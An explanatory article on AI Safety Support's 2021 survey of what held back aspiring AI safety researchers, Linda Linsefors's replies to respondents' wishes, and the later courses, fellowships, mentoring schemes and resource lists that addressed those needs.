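# AI Safety Support's 2021 career bottlenecks survey and its replies

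## The survey and who answered it

AI safety is research and related work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In early 2021 the field was small and had no standard entry route. Few professors worked on it, it had no dedicated journal, and even internships were hard to get. AI Safety Support (AISS), a small organisation founded by JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors, tried to help newcomers overcome these obstacles. Early that year it ran the AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey, which asked people who wanted to work on AI safety what held them back and what help they wanted.

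Linsefors then answered many of the wishes, first by email and later in a public post titled "AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses". The post is practical, and most of its answers are a line or two with a link. Linsefors wrote it in the first person, so its opinions, a few of them strong, are Linsefors's and not necessarily Hepburn's. Readers can compare what newcomers thought they lacked with what an insider thought was already available to them. The reliability of that comparison depends on who filled in the survey and which wishes the post included.

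### What AI Safety Support was for

AISS began in May 2020 as an initiative with a web page. That October it became an incorporated association in Australia, a simple legal form for non-profit groups. On 19 November, Linsefors announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in AI safety post their work. By then both founders had been spending most of their working time on it for several months.

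AI Safety Support (AISS) said it aimed to fill gaps in the AI safety "career pipeline", the path from taking an interest in the subject to doing research on it for a living. Its founders, Hepburn and Linsefors, wanted to help early-career researchers and people moving from other work, and to reduce friction for those already trying to do something. In November 2020 they were offering online discussion days, a shared calendar of events, a list of study resources, a trial mentorship scheme, a chat group and calls with either founder. They said they didn't have all the answers, but thought they could give newcomers a better map. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a topic page that collects posts by and about AISS, describes the wider purpose of this work as reducing existential and catastrophic risk from AI by supporting people who want to work on it.

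Hepburn described the daily work more fully in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection of conversations with people in the field. Much of the work was deciding who should talk to whom and introducing them, since people put off approaching strangers for fear of rejection. Hepburn would then follow up to keep them to their plans. About two new people a week came to Hepburn, most of them early in a research career. At that rate, Hepburn would talk to roughly a hundred people a year, all of whom had already found AISS, while a survey could reach people who had not.

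### From a wish list to a public post

The survey included questions about what information respondents were missing, what would help them and why they might not work on AI safety. The reply post was based on the most open-ended question, which began "Anything you would like help with? What would make you more efficient?" and ended with an invitation to share a wish list.

One respondent wished for good books and another for some time on specialised computer chips. Others wanted decent pay and job security, or a cure for problems with executive function (the mental skills of planning and getting started). An open question like this is good for finding needs that nobody designing a form would have thought of, but it doesn't reliably measure how common each need is. Someone who asked for a reading list may have needed money just as badly but not thought to mention it, or not thought that AISS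 could help. The answers also don't show what was actually holding people back, since someone could get the book they wanted and still be stuck.

Linsefors wrote the answers as an email to every respondent who had left an address and replied before 4 March 2021. The public version of 28 May has the same text, with typos corrected and some information updated. Linsefors meant it as a reply to these people's specific requests, not as a research report on the survey, and several answers end with an offer to talk further. The survey was still open when the post appeared, and Linsefors invited people who had not yet answered to fill it in, so AISS's final data may include people who never got the email.

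### Where the respondents came from

AISS did not publish a full account of the results, and Linsefors, who left the organisation a few months later, never got round to analysing them. Most of what outsiders know about the respondents comes from an analysis from late 2022 and the comments beneath it.

Ash Jafari analysed the survey in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022). "Field-building" here means enlarging and improving a research field, as opposed to doing the research. The first version described the respondents as people AISS had worked with before. Linsefors commented that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could and that most respondents had had no earlier contact with the organisation. Jafari then corrected the text.

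Linsefors also estimated, from the timing of the responses, that about half the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes popular videos explaining AI safety. Presumably responses jumped when Miles mentioned the survey, though Linsefors did not go into detail. Timing is reasonable evidence, but it cannot separate Miles's viewers from people who heard of the survey elsewhere in the same week, so the figure is rough.

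Even if the figure of half is only approximate, it affects how to interpret the results. People who come to a subject through videos have often had no colleague or supervisor to tell them which grants exist or which programmes take beginners, so one would expect them to ask for things that insiders regard as common knowledge. A survey spread mainly through research groups would probably have drawn fewer such requests and more specialised ones. The Miles audience therefore makes the survey a better guide to interested outsiders than to, say, doctoral students who already work with a safety researcher.

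The survey provides no information about people who weren't already interested in AI safety. In early 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, chosen from those with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), as Gates reported in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023). The people who answered the AISS survey already knew about alignment, so their answers could not show what kept the other 59% out of AI safety.

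### Industry and academia

Jafari did the analysis for the AI Safety Field-Building Hub, a project Gates had launched in July 2022 to interest AI researchers in safety. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initially paid for most of the Hub's work, and the Hub wound down about six months later as that money ran out. The EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety* lists Jafari's piece under 5 December 2022, when the AISS data were nearly two years old. Jafari had asked AISS for them and looked at them alongside a large survey of machine learning researchers and another survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

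Jafari split the AISS respondents by which description they said best fitted their current situation, and compared those in industry with those in academia. The question about what would help them got answers from 89 people in industry and 31 in academia, so the survey had at least 120 respondents. The question about what information they were missing got answers from 38 and 27 respectively.

People in industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships and fellowships, and in signalling value (how an activity would look to a future employer). They were also more concerned about funding, which surprised Jafari. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field, and ideas for problems or projects.

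The funding result seems less surprising when the two groups' positions are compared. A doctoral student or postdoc already has a stipend or salary, and often some freedom to steer the research towards safety, but lacks a topic. A software engineer who wants to do the same work has to give up a wage and persuade somebody that years of writing software are relevant experience. Each group may therefore have asked for what its present position did not supply, which was project ideas for academics and money and credentials for people in industry. Jafari did not offer this interpretation.

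It is hard to tell how solid the differences are, because Jafari's written summary gives their direction but no percentages, and the samples are small. Even if both groups were random samples, which is a generous assumption, and about half of each wanted some item, the shares in groups of 89 and 31 people would have to differ by around 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. With groups of 38 and 27, the gap would have to be about 25 points. Among 27 academics, one person changing an answer moves the result by nearly four points. Jafari included every question with at least 30 responses, but evidently counted both groups together, since fewer than 30 academics answered the question on missing information.

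The sample sizes also hint at a difference between academics and people in industry. If everyone who answered about missing information also answered about help, then 27 of 31 academics named something they did not know, compared with 38 of 89 people in industry. This fits the idea that academics lacked orientation while people in industry lacked a position. But the difference could equally come from the form's layout or from how Jafari sorted the answers, so it deserves little weight.

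Of 61 people in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course survey, only two said they would seek funding as their next step, while the vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AISS respondents who worried about funding, because jobs and fellowships also pay, and people may want money without planning to apply for a grant. But the apparent demand for funding depends heavily on the question asked, and "funding" in the AISS data may not mean grants in particular.

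Jafari cautioned that the studies were not randomised and had not been rigorously analysed, that the line between industry and academia was blurry, and that the results were meant to give a sense of direction. New programmes had also opened since early 2021, so the same survey might have given somewhat different results in 2022. I would keep the broad contrast between the two groups, which makes sense for independent reasons, and ignore any finer ranking of their needs.

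### How many wanted something that already existed

When estimating Miles's share of the respondents in a comment beneath Jafari's analysis, Linsefors also wrote that a substantial fraction of respondents had wanted some kind of help or resource that already existed but that they did not know about. Linsefors could no longer remember the percentage, but thought it was between 20% and 70%.

If true, this matters a great deal for anyone deciding how to help, because building a new course or fund is slow and expensive, while telling people about an existing one costs very little. If the share was 20%, most respondents either wanted something that didn't exist or already knew what was available, so publicity would have been useful but secondary. Publicity should have been the main job if the share was 70%, since most respondents would then have lacked information. In a group of 120, the range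 is 24 to 84 people. Linsefors gave no reason to prefer the middle of the range, so it would be a mistake to summarize it as "about 45%".

The range also relies on a nearly two-year-old memory of a count that nobody has published. It might be too high. Linsefors had searched the wishes for ones with a useful answer and then spent time writing the answers, so those wishes would probably be easier to remember than the rest.

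The figure also depends on what counts as existing, and the same answers could plausibly put it near either end of the range. A wish for a job board in the field is easy to classify, because there was one and Linsefors linked to it. A wish to do research alongside someone more experienced is harder. Linsefors pointed to internships of that kind but warned that they were usually very competitive, and a respondent who had applied for three of them and failed would not have felt that the wish had been granted.

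So the recollection is decent evidence that the problem was common enough for an organiser to notice, but it is almost useless as a measure of how common it was. A proper count would have needed a second reader and a written rule for cases like the internship.

### The wishes without an answer

The reply post can't replace that count, because Linsefors chose what went into it. It contains about two dozen wishes under six headings, and Linsefors said the list was incomplete and covered only wishes that had some sort of useful response. This was sensible for the original purpose, since people don't want an email telling them that no help is available.

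The selection skews the post as evidence about the field, though. Wish after wish is followed by a link, so a reader could easily conclude that AI safety in 2021 had most of what newcomers needed and was merely bad at advertising it. The post would give that impression whether five wishes went unanswered or fifty. Linsefors does acknowledge in a few entries that the thing requested was not available, most clearly in the one on job security for junior researchers, but those entries are included because there was still advice to give. The post also doesn't show how many respondents made each request, so readers can't tell whether it came from one person or forty.

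The wishes Linsefors had no response to would have been more useful to somebody planning a new programme than the ones with responses, because they are the most likely to reveal a real gap. A reader asked at the time whether a list of them would follow, in the only comment the EA Forum records under the post, but nobody replied there.

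## Requests for information on studying, research areas and jobs

Linsefors answered many of the requests for information with links. These are only useful while someone maintains the pages, and even in 2021 Linsefors had to attach warnings to some of the links.

### Reading lists and courses

Linsefors told people to pick any of several reading lists or to start with the "sequences" (ordered series of posts) on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. People who wanted to explain the subject to others were referred to Miles's videos. Miles recommended starting with the ideas that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources, and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

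One respondent asked for online courses with tough problem sets, quizzes and tests. Linsefors linked to an unfinished course that had run out of money. As far as Linsefors knew, the completed lessons and their quizzes still worked, which made the course better than a reading list for someone who wanted to test their understanding.

Fuller courses came later. In *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, advertised an eight-week online course for spring 2023. It was for people who already knew deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems, so it suited a doctoral student better than a typical viewer of Miles's videos. By 2026 there was much more to choose from. The 5 June issue of *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), a weekly newsletter, listed 12 new training programmes, counting repeat sessions separately. They ranged from a reading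 group on a single book to month-long courses that selected applicants for mathematical strength. The previous week's issue had listed none, so 12 was not a typical weekly number, but a newcomer in 2026 probably needed more help choosing a course than finding one.

### Research maps and a journal

Respondents also wanted to see what the field was working on. Linsefors recommended a map of AI safety research but did not know whether anyone still updated it. One respondent wanted a searchable, frequently updated database of papers. Linsefors suggested the Transformative AI Safety Bibliographic Database, which seemed to fit the description, and a database of everything the Alignment Newsletter had summarised. The maintainers of the second database updated it often, but it covered only part of the field and had no real search function.

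In late 2025, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the home page of the volunteer-run site AISafety.com, offered a map of organisations, programmes and projects that its maintainers had updated five days before. The map helps people looking for an employer, but someone looking for a research topic can only partly infer from it which problems are open and how the approaches to them relate.

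In response to a wish for academic journals, Linsefors said that there was no AI safety journal but that the Alignment Forum was better, because "peer-review sucks" and journals don't even have a comment section. Linsefors added that some respected people disagreed, and suggested publishing at the safety workshops attached to many AI conferences as a second option.

The argument about comments is reasonable, since a forum post can get criticism within hours and everyone can read it. But publication also gives strangers a quick way to judge a newcomer. Pablo Moreno, one of four doctoral students on a panel that AI Safety Support held in November 2021, said that university admissions committees focus on publications as evidence that an applicant can do research. Stephen Casper, another panellist, thought a good blog post could belong on a résumé in AI safety, which is less true in other fields.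 Both can be right because they were describing different readers. Respondents who hoped to start a doctorate would have done better to follow Linsefors's suggestion about workshops than the one about the forum.

### Graduate degrees

Linsefors could name few graduate programmes focused on AI safety when asked. The foundation Open Philanthropy offered a fellowship for doctoral students. Anyone accepted for a machine learning doctorate at Berkeley could join the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The British programme Safe & Trusted AI mainly covered near-term problems but allowed long-term work. Linsefors also listed six more universities that seemed like good places to study, and invited readers to help make a better resource.

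In December 2021, AISS published a fuller guide, an edited transcript of the November panel. The panellists mostly talked about supervisors, whereas Linsefors had listed institutions. Casper thought applicants gave too much weight to finding a supervisor who worked explicitly on safety, and too little to finding a good one with interesting students. Moreno, whose own university had nobody working on AI safety, advised asking a supervisor's current students how happy they were and how much freedom they had. Rachel Freedman said that spending a year strengthening a failed application was worthwhile only if the applicant did research during that year. For people studying alone, Casper recommended choosing a subfield, reading and taking notes on 40 or 50 papers in it, and then producing something such as a survey or a research proposal. Casper would have traded any class for one of these "deep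 dives".

This is more useful than a list of universities, particularly for people who cannot move to Berkeley or Oxford. Its main weakness is that all four panellists were successful applicants, so they could say what they had done but not whether rejected applicants had done the same.

Another respondent wanted positions with lower educational requirements, as a stepping stone to research. Linsefors mentioned grants for independent work and research engineering jobs at companies such as DeepMind, which were very competitive, but added that a stepping stone "is exactly what a PhD is". A doctorate is a junior research post that doesn't itself require a doctorate. In later comments, Hepburn wrote that a PhD wasn't necessary to get into research and that universities were very inefficient places to gain competence. Hepburn thought reviewers rely on credentials because they are easy to check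 and everyone understands them.

The doctoral route has since become better established. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people hoping to start in autumn 2025, argued that junior safety researchers should apply because applying takes fairly little effort and they could still leave if something better came up. The *Autumn Newsletter* (2025) of AIGI, an AI governance research group in Oxford, announced a new cohort of doctoral students in technical AI governance, a far more specific option than any on Linsefors's list.

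### What employers want

One respondent asked for detailed wish lists from employers on the qualifications a safety researcher should have. Linsefors replied that no one knows exactly what a person needs to know, though some people had made reading lists based on educated guesses. The most important thing for getting a research job was having one's own ideas and opinions about what research to do. Even internship applicants were often asked for a research proposal. Linsefors therefore suggested learning enough to start asking questions, then learning whatever was needed to answer them.

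Unlike a list of qualifications, this gives people a reason to stop preparing. It doesn't explain how to find a question, but Hepburn proposed a method in a July 2021 post on starting without a mentor or a laboratory. Hepburn advised readers to follow whatever interests them and write down questions instead of notes, especially about things that seem missing, unclear or wrong. Eventually one question would keep coming back, and they should make that their project, whether or not anyone else cared about it. Hepburn thought people spent too long on prerequisites, arguing that six months of extra mathematics would advance the field no more than six months on a failed project, and that the project would also teach research skills.

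A commenter objected that some people don't feel held back enough. A beginner in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) might not know that the software was silently capping the rewards, which would make much of the work useless. Courses tend to teach such details in the right order. Hepburn conceded that advice does not suit everyone, but still favoured trying the harder thing first and falling back on a course. The objection seems right for experiments that involve a lot of engineering. It is weaker against another of Hepburn's suggestions, writing a clearer explanation of part of somebody else's work, because mistakes there do little harm and readers can point them out.

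Two later studies surveyed employers. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running leading organisations in the field. According to its *Survey results*, respondents strongly urged applicants to make their work public through projects, posts and videos, because employers need to see that a person is competent, proactive and reasonable. Several said that a short course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired. The people they found hardest to recruit included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

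The second study came from MATS, which runs a fellowship pairing new researchers with mentors. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. The resulting report, published in 2026, is much less encouraging. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired very selectively and preferred people who needed little supervision. They gave the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to praise from a trusted colleague who had, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications.

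The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the respondents who told 80,000 Hours that a short course could be enough explicitly excluded technical research jobs, which were the main subject of the MATS interviews. Someone with policy experience might therefore need only a course, while an aspiring researcher faced a much harder market. Neither study quantifies this. The 80,000 Hours newsletter gives no counts beyond "several", and MATS described its report as a synthesis of impressions.

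The MATS interviews only partly support Linsefors on the question of ideas. Interviewees valued "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, and MATS called it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. But most of the demand at the time was for "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. They need good judgement about which experiment to run next, but not an original view of what the field should study. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, Linsefors's advice will fit the job market better in a few years than it did in 2025. This is a forecast, though, and a reader who asked how well the 2024 edition had held up was told that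 MATS had not formally checked.

Linsefors's answer also left out references. A newcomer with excellent ideas but nobody to vouch for them would struggle in the job market that MATS describes. MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important hiring channel, and it chose which organisations to approach. But some interviewees also criticised fellowships, saying that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision.

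For actual vacancies, Linsefors pointed to the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed more than 300 AI safety roles by the time of the employer survey. Linsefors later became warier of the board, and a list of resources that Linsefors maintains now includes a warning that it has jobs at companies such as OpenAI that make AI more capable. Linsefors asks readers not to apply for them, and not to assume that even the safety roles there are good places to work, because in Linsefors's view such companies speed up AI development and so leave less time to solve the safety problem. But some safety work happens only at such companies, so people who follow this advice cannot do it. MATS says, for instance, that people outside the leading companies cannot study how to put safety measures into widely used AI products.

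### Economics and other disciplines

A respondent who believed economics had a lot to offer struggled to see any opportunities. Linsefors agreed on both points, replying that other fields could very likely contribute but that no established research approach built on them. Linsefors added that nobody should expect a path to be laid out in such a young field, advised the respondent to find their own research question, and invited them to ask for more help because finding one is hard.

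This was honest, but it left newcomers with a hard task they were poorly equipped for. An economist who is new to AI safety doesn't yet know which of its problems resemble problems in economics. Within a year, a new programme divided the work differently. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a three-month fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pays individuals and small projects, gave it $305,000 in late 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote in the fund's report on that round, *December 2021*, that the mentors would select the projects and that the strength of the mentors was the main reason for the grant. The fund's biggest worry was that fellows with little previous connection to AI safety might not stay in the field.

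The first PIBBSS fellowship, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that the programme made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Ten mentors answered a survey, and eight of them thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. PIBBSS said it had not seen the worry about fellows leaving borne out, but that it was largely too early to tell. After the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows, the organisers, Nora and Dusan, said they were pleasantly surprised by the degree of lasting commitment.

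These are the organisers' own judgements, made without a comparison group, so they are modest evidence that the fellowship changed careers. They are better evidence that people from other fields could do relevant work once someone helped them find a topic. In 2023, for example, Gabriel Weil developed a proposal to use strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals, which the standard economic model of rational choice does not cover.

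Economists remained scarce, with about two among the first 20 fellows, compared with about five from philosophy. The organisers admitted doing badly at attracting theoretical social scientists, including institutional economists. Most projects in 2023 concerned natural systems rather than social ones. The organisers also found that academic incentives pushed some fellows to write papers when forum posts would have spread their ideas sooner. Linsefors made a similar complaint about journals.

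By 2026 PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni and was recruiting for its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend of $3,000 a month. The call for applications listed political and economic theory among the relevant fields and didn't require applicants to have a specific project in mind. For an economist with a doctorate, this is a much better answer than Linsefors could give in 2021. The fellowship helps an undergraduate much less, because it is for people with doctoral-level research experience.

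It also does little for people who want to contribute something other than research. Interviews published in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety from fields such as government, law and consulting, and seven people on the hiring side. Thirteen of the professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, said the move was the most complicated career change they had made. Three organisations admitted that they struggled to assess credentials from outside the field, and five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional competence. One product specialist was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Most of these professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated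 than average. Even so, their accounts resemble the economist's complaint from 2021, in that people in the field said they wanted someone with their background but could not tell them what to do next.

### Computing power and OpenAI's models

One of the two wishes about equipment was for time on specialised chips. Linsefors had heard that Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud gave most people who asked free access to Google's own chips, called TPUs. These were much harder to work with than ordinary graphics processors, which people could rent cheaply elsewhere. Academics and others doing safety research later gained a more direct option, as CAIS's *Field Building* offers them free use of a computing cluster that can train and run large AI systems.

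In response to the request for easier access to OpenAI's technology, Linsefors suggested using an open-source replica of GPT-3 that the volunteer group EleutherAI was building. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's best-known language model. For some safety research, an open replica is preferable because researchers can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Access to the original later became less of an obstacle, and in 2023 Sambita Modak, a PIBBSS fellow, used GPT-3 to study how traits of a text evolve when a model repeatedly rewrites it.

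### AI Safety Support's own lists and guides

The first entry in the reply post was a wish for a list of resources, which AISS already had. Its "lots of links" page collected courses, research agendas, funders, communities and career advice. When AISS paused in July 2023, a user commenting on the announcement called the page a favourite overview of the field. *AI safety starter pack*, a guide for beginners, referred readers to AISS's resources and to Hepburn's post on starting independently.

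Linsefors, who had left AISS in 2021, kept the page going after the organisation paused. Linsefors describes the upkeep as sporadic, and the last recorded update was on 13 December 2024. The books section was fairly current by then, but every research agenda with a date beside it was from 2020 or earlier, and the page still introduced AISS with the words "that's us!" more than a year after the pause. It remains a decent place to look something up. The page recommends that people who feel overwhelmed contact AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that offers guidance.

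The graduate guide and Hepburn's post are also still online, but as fixed texts rather than ongoing services. Advice on choosing a supervisor ages slowly, but a list of open programmes, such as AISS's longest-lasting project, can be wrong within a fortnight.

In January 2023 AISS launched aisafety.training, a public listing of programmes, conferences and other events with their application deadlines. Staff had kept it as an internal document for some time and used it in career coaching calls. AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* said the listing would reduce the field's reliance on word of mouth. This was a sensible aim, because many survey respondents had not known about help that already existed. The announcement also invited volunteers to join Alignment Ecosystem Development, which was already working on the listing. That group's involvement probably explains why the listing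 survived when AISS paused six months later.

The listing then became part of AISafety.com, whose founders had often heard that people struggled to find the right resources. *Resources for AI Safety*, which announced the site, described a "list-of-lists" that relied on volunteers and one organiser's own money. *New weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training* reported that the team had merged the aisafety.training mailing with a sister site's and created a joint web page. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* explained that the team had later split this page into one for events and one for training, and had added each programme's cost or stipend and how hard it was to get into.

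Bryce Robertson, who leads Alignment Ecosystem Development, has said that otherwise useful lists generally go out of date, and he published a maintenance schedule to prevent this. The team checks for new events and programmes twice a week, looks for changed deadlines every two weeks and reviews most of the other lists every three months. The jobs list updates automatically from the 80,000 Hours database, the source that Linsefors recommended in 2021. The weekly newsletter was still appearing in June 2026, almost three years after AISS paused.

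## Requests for mentors, colleagues and personal support

Quite a few respondents wanted help that takes someone's time week after week, such as mentoring. A mentor has to set aside hours for each newcomer, whereas a reading list written in one afternoon can serve thousands of people. In the reply post for AI Safety Support (AISS), Linsefors answered each of these respondents, but some of the answers depended on time and money that AISS didn't yet have.

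### Working with someone more experienced

Besides the competitive internships, Linsefors suggested AI Safety Camp to the respondent who wanted to do research alongside someone more experienced. In this programme, newcomers do a research project in a team. Linsefors added that AISS would probably run another round of its own mentorship programme, but didn't know when.

AI Safety Support (2020) had spoken to people who wanted a mentor and to others who were willing to be one, and offered to pair them up in an experimental first round. As a rule of thumb, mentors had to be at least third-year doctoral students or independent researchers with a few publications. The founders noted that this already made someone more senior than most people in such a new field. Anyone could be a mentee, and people could sign up as both mentor and mentee. Sign-ups closed on 30 November 2020 and AISS planned to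 match people during December, so no mentoring would start before January.

AISS had said that a second round would depend entirely on interest in the first, from both mentors and mentees. Linsefors's statement in May 2021 that there would "probably" be one therefore suggests that the first round had gone well enough. AISS does not appear to have published how many pairs it made or what became of them. The second round probably never took place, as there is no sign of it.

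### The Mentors and Mentees pilot

AISS returned to mentoring in June 2022, when Marius Hobbhahn started a programme called Mentors and Mentees. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the pilot and AISS helped organise it. The programme was for people who could not take a full-time course, or who had just missed one that ran once a year.

The mentorship lasted three to five months by default. In a first call, the mentor and mentee agreed on topics, weekly hours and a schedule. The mentee then mostly read and wrote summaries alone, and met the mentor for 30 or 60 minutes every two weeks. Near the end, the mentee produced something small, such as a blog post explaining a favourite piece of reading, and the two discussed which jobs, doctorates or grants to apply for. Most mentees were master's or doctoral students in computer science, machine learning or physics.

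The pilot had 5 mentors and 10 to 15 mentees, some of whom took breaks or stopped early. After about five months, the organisers evaluated the three mentees who had finished or nearly finished, each of whom had put in 50 to 100 hours. They estimated that the programme had made them 15, 20 and 30 percentage points more likely to go deeper into AI safety, for example through independent research or a full-time job. They also estimated that it had saved them 0, 3 and 10 months. All three would recommend it to a friend in a similar position.

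Taken at face value, these effects are large for so little of a mentor's time. The organisers thought a gain of 10 percentage points or three months would justify 5 to 15 hours of mentoring, and only the estimate of zero months fell short of that.

The estimates are very weak evidence of what the mentoring achieved. Each mentee had to guess what would have happened without the programme, and gave that guess to the people who had arranged the mentoring. The estimates come only from the three who stuck with it and exclude those who dropped out, who had probably gained least. All three were also paid. The default rate was $30 an hour, about twice what a teaching assistant earns in Germany, and a student paid that much to read about AI safety might well have gone deeper into it without a mentor.

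A comparison group, such as suitable applicants for whom the organisers had no mentor, would have dealt with some of these problems, but three mentees would still have been far too few. If mentoring raised someone's chance of entering the field from 50% to 70%, an average of 2.1 of the three would enter instead of 1.5, and nobody could distinguish this from luck. Detecting such an effect reliably would take roughly 90 mentees and 90 similar people without mentors, far more than a programme with five mentors could handle. The organisers also hoped that more than 80% of those who finished would be able to get funding for full-time study or research. This goal was easier to check, but the evaluation came too early to test it.

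The mentors' verdicts are more useful because they were judging how their own time was used. Three of the five thought mentoring had been worth their time. The other two were unsure but thought it would be under slightly different conditions. All five were willing to continue, two of them only with changes. They agreed that mentoring makes sense only if the mentee can reliably find five hours a week. Some mentees had promised more time than they had, and the organisers suspected that the pay had encouraged this, so they made the programme unpaid by default and kept some money for people who needed it. However, one applicant, a master's student with precarious finances, wrote that financial support would probably let them commit twice as many hours.

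Soon after the organisers opened the programme to applicants from anywhere, they warned that the new mentors were busy and that they couldn't promise a match. No later evaluation seems to exist. In *AI Safety Mentors and Mentees Program*, a topic page last edited in May 2023, Wache described the programme as matchmaking plus some structure. The page also collects research posts connected with the programme, including one by Fabien Roger. Some mentoring relationships may therefore have led to research, though a post's inclusion on the page doesn't show how much the mentor contributed.

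### Why mentors stayed scarce

Volunteers at AI Safety Quest made the next attempt with Sci.STEPS, a mentoring programme for young scientists. AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS (2024) argued that mentoring had not kept pace with the growth in months-long bootcamps and research programmes. A commenter added that mentoring was among the most frequent requests in AI Safety Quest's advice calls. The two groups planned a pilot in which unpaid mentors would meet their mentees six times over three months.

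The pairs met about six times on average, and mentees described the experience as very positive, according to AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS's *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia*. The organisers gave no figures for how many pairs there were or what the mentees did next. They wanted to repeat the pilot, but many of them had taken new jobs or time-consuming projects, so they merged it into the general Sci.STEPS programme. That programme had two mentors who focused explicitly on AI safety for its February to April 2026 season (Sci.STEPS, 2025).

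Two mentors is very few for a field that by then had dozens of courses, and the organisers said they usually had more mentees than mentors. The hiring managers MATS interviewed in 2025 had much the same problem inside their organisations. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a scheme that shows how much time mentoring can take. Hubinger took on 14 people from an introductory course and spoke to each for half an hour a week, then kept half of them and doubled the length of the calls. The calls took seven hours a week in both stages, even with another organisation handling the interviews and logistics.

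Programmes built around the mentor's own research have an advantage here, because the mentor gets some work done in return. AI Safety Camp's organiser Remmelt Ellen said in the same interviews that participants used to think up their own projects, often poor ones, and then ask for mentors, who often weren't very interested and rarely came back. So for the following edition the camp asked mentors to propose the projects.

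SPAR, a remote part-time research programme, offers mentors extra help with their projects. Mentors give between 2 and 10 hours a week and mentees between 5 and 20, for about three months. This time commitment is far greater than the fortnightly call in Mentors and Mentees, though a SPAR mentor's hours may cover several people. SPAR ran a round from February to May 2025. That summer, a programme in Cambridge also paired newcomers with experienced mentors. They spent a week together in person, then continued remotely with weekly meetings.

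AI Safety Camp has been the most durable of Linsefors's suggestions. It ran its tenth edition in 2025 and was still raising money in early 2026. Participants' experiences can vary a lot. In its account of the results, the camp listed 23 team members for one project in the tenth edition, on the inner workings of AI models that process numerical data over time. A newcomer in a team that size has plenty of colleagues but can't expect much individual attention. Hepburn also warned against reading too much into how somebody performs at the camp, since a good researcher might end up on a doomed project or be the only strong member of a team.

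### Meeting other researchers

Another respondent wished for "hanging out with AI Alignment researchers", and someone else wanted to feel part of a community of like-minded people. Linsefors thought the second wish was important and advised making friends along the way, then going to events in person once the pandemic allowed. In the meantime, people could use an events calendar and an online chat group, and AISS would resume its own events once it had sorted out funding and staffing.

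The main events had been the AI Safety Discussion Days, which AISS held online from June 2020. By that autumn they took place on two Mondays in most months, one in the evening and one in the morning, British time, so that people in the Americas and Asia could each attend one. Each lasted three and a half hours and usually began with a talk. According to *Discussion Days*, AISS's page about the events, participants then either spoke in pairs or suggested topics, voted on them and split into groups of three to five.

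The talks were about unfinished research. Vanessa Kosoy presented a draft proposal for AI systems that learn what people want by asking them questions, and a team from AI Safety Camp asked for feedback on early results. AISS told speakers to concentrate on what they found interesting and not to worry too much about whether everyone could follow. This probably helped attract researchers, and it gave newcomers a chance to meet them. But a respondent who knew the subject only from Robert Miles's videos could easily have been lost for the first hour.

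The last Discussion Days were in March 2021, two months before the reply post appeared. AISS held one more event that April, a six-day online "unconference", where participants supply the programme. One participant wrote afterwards that AI safety had been "only a distant fuzzy idea" before the event and that it now felt like finding a new tribe. AI Safety Support's *Past Events* has many comments like this, chosen by the organisers, but no attendance figures. The most careful comment comes from an earlier unconference, in May 2020. That participant felt more motivated, "at least temporarily", and had met possible collaborators, but noted that the value would depend on whether they actually collaborated, which AISS doesn't seem to have checked.

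AI Safety Support later proposed another kind of event for people who do research alone. Its *Enabling more feedback* pointed out that they miss the casual comments others get from colleagues over lunch, and that sending a draft to a stranger is intimidating. The events would be discussions of perhaps 90 minutes that people could leave whenever they liked.

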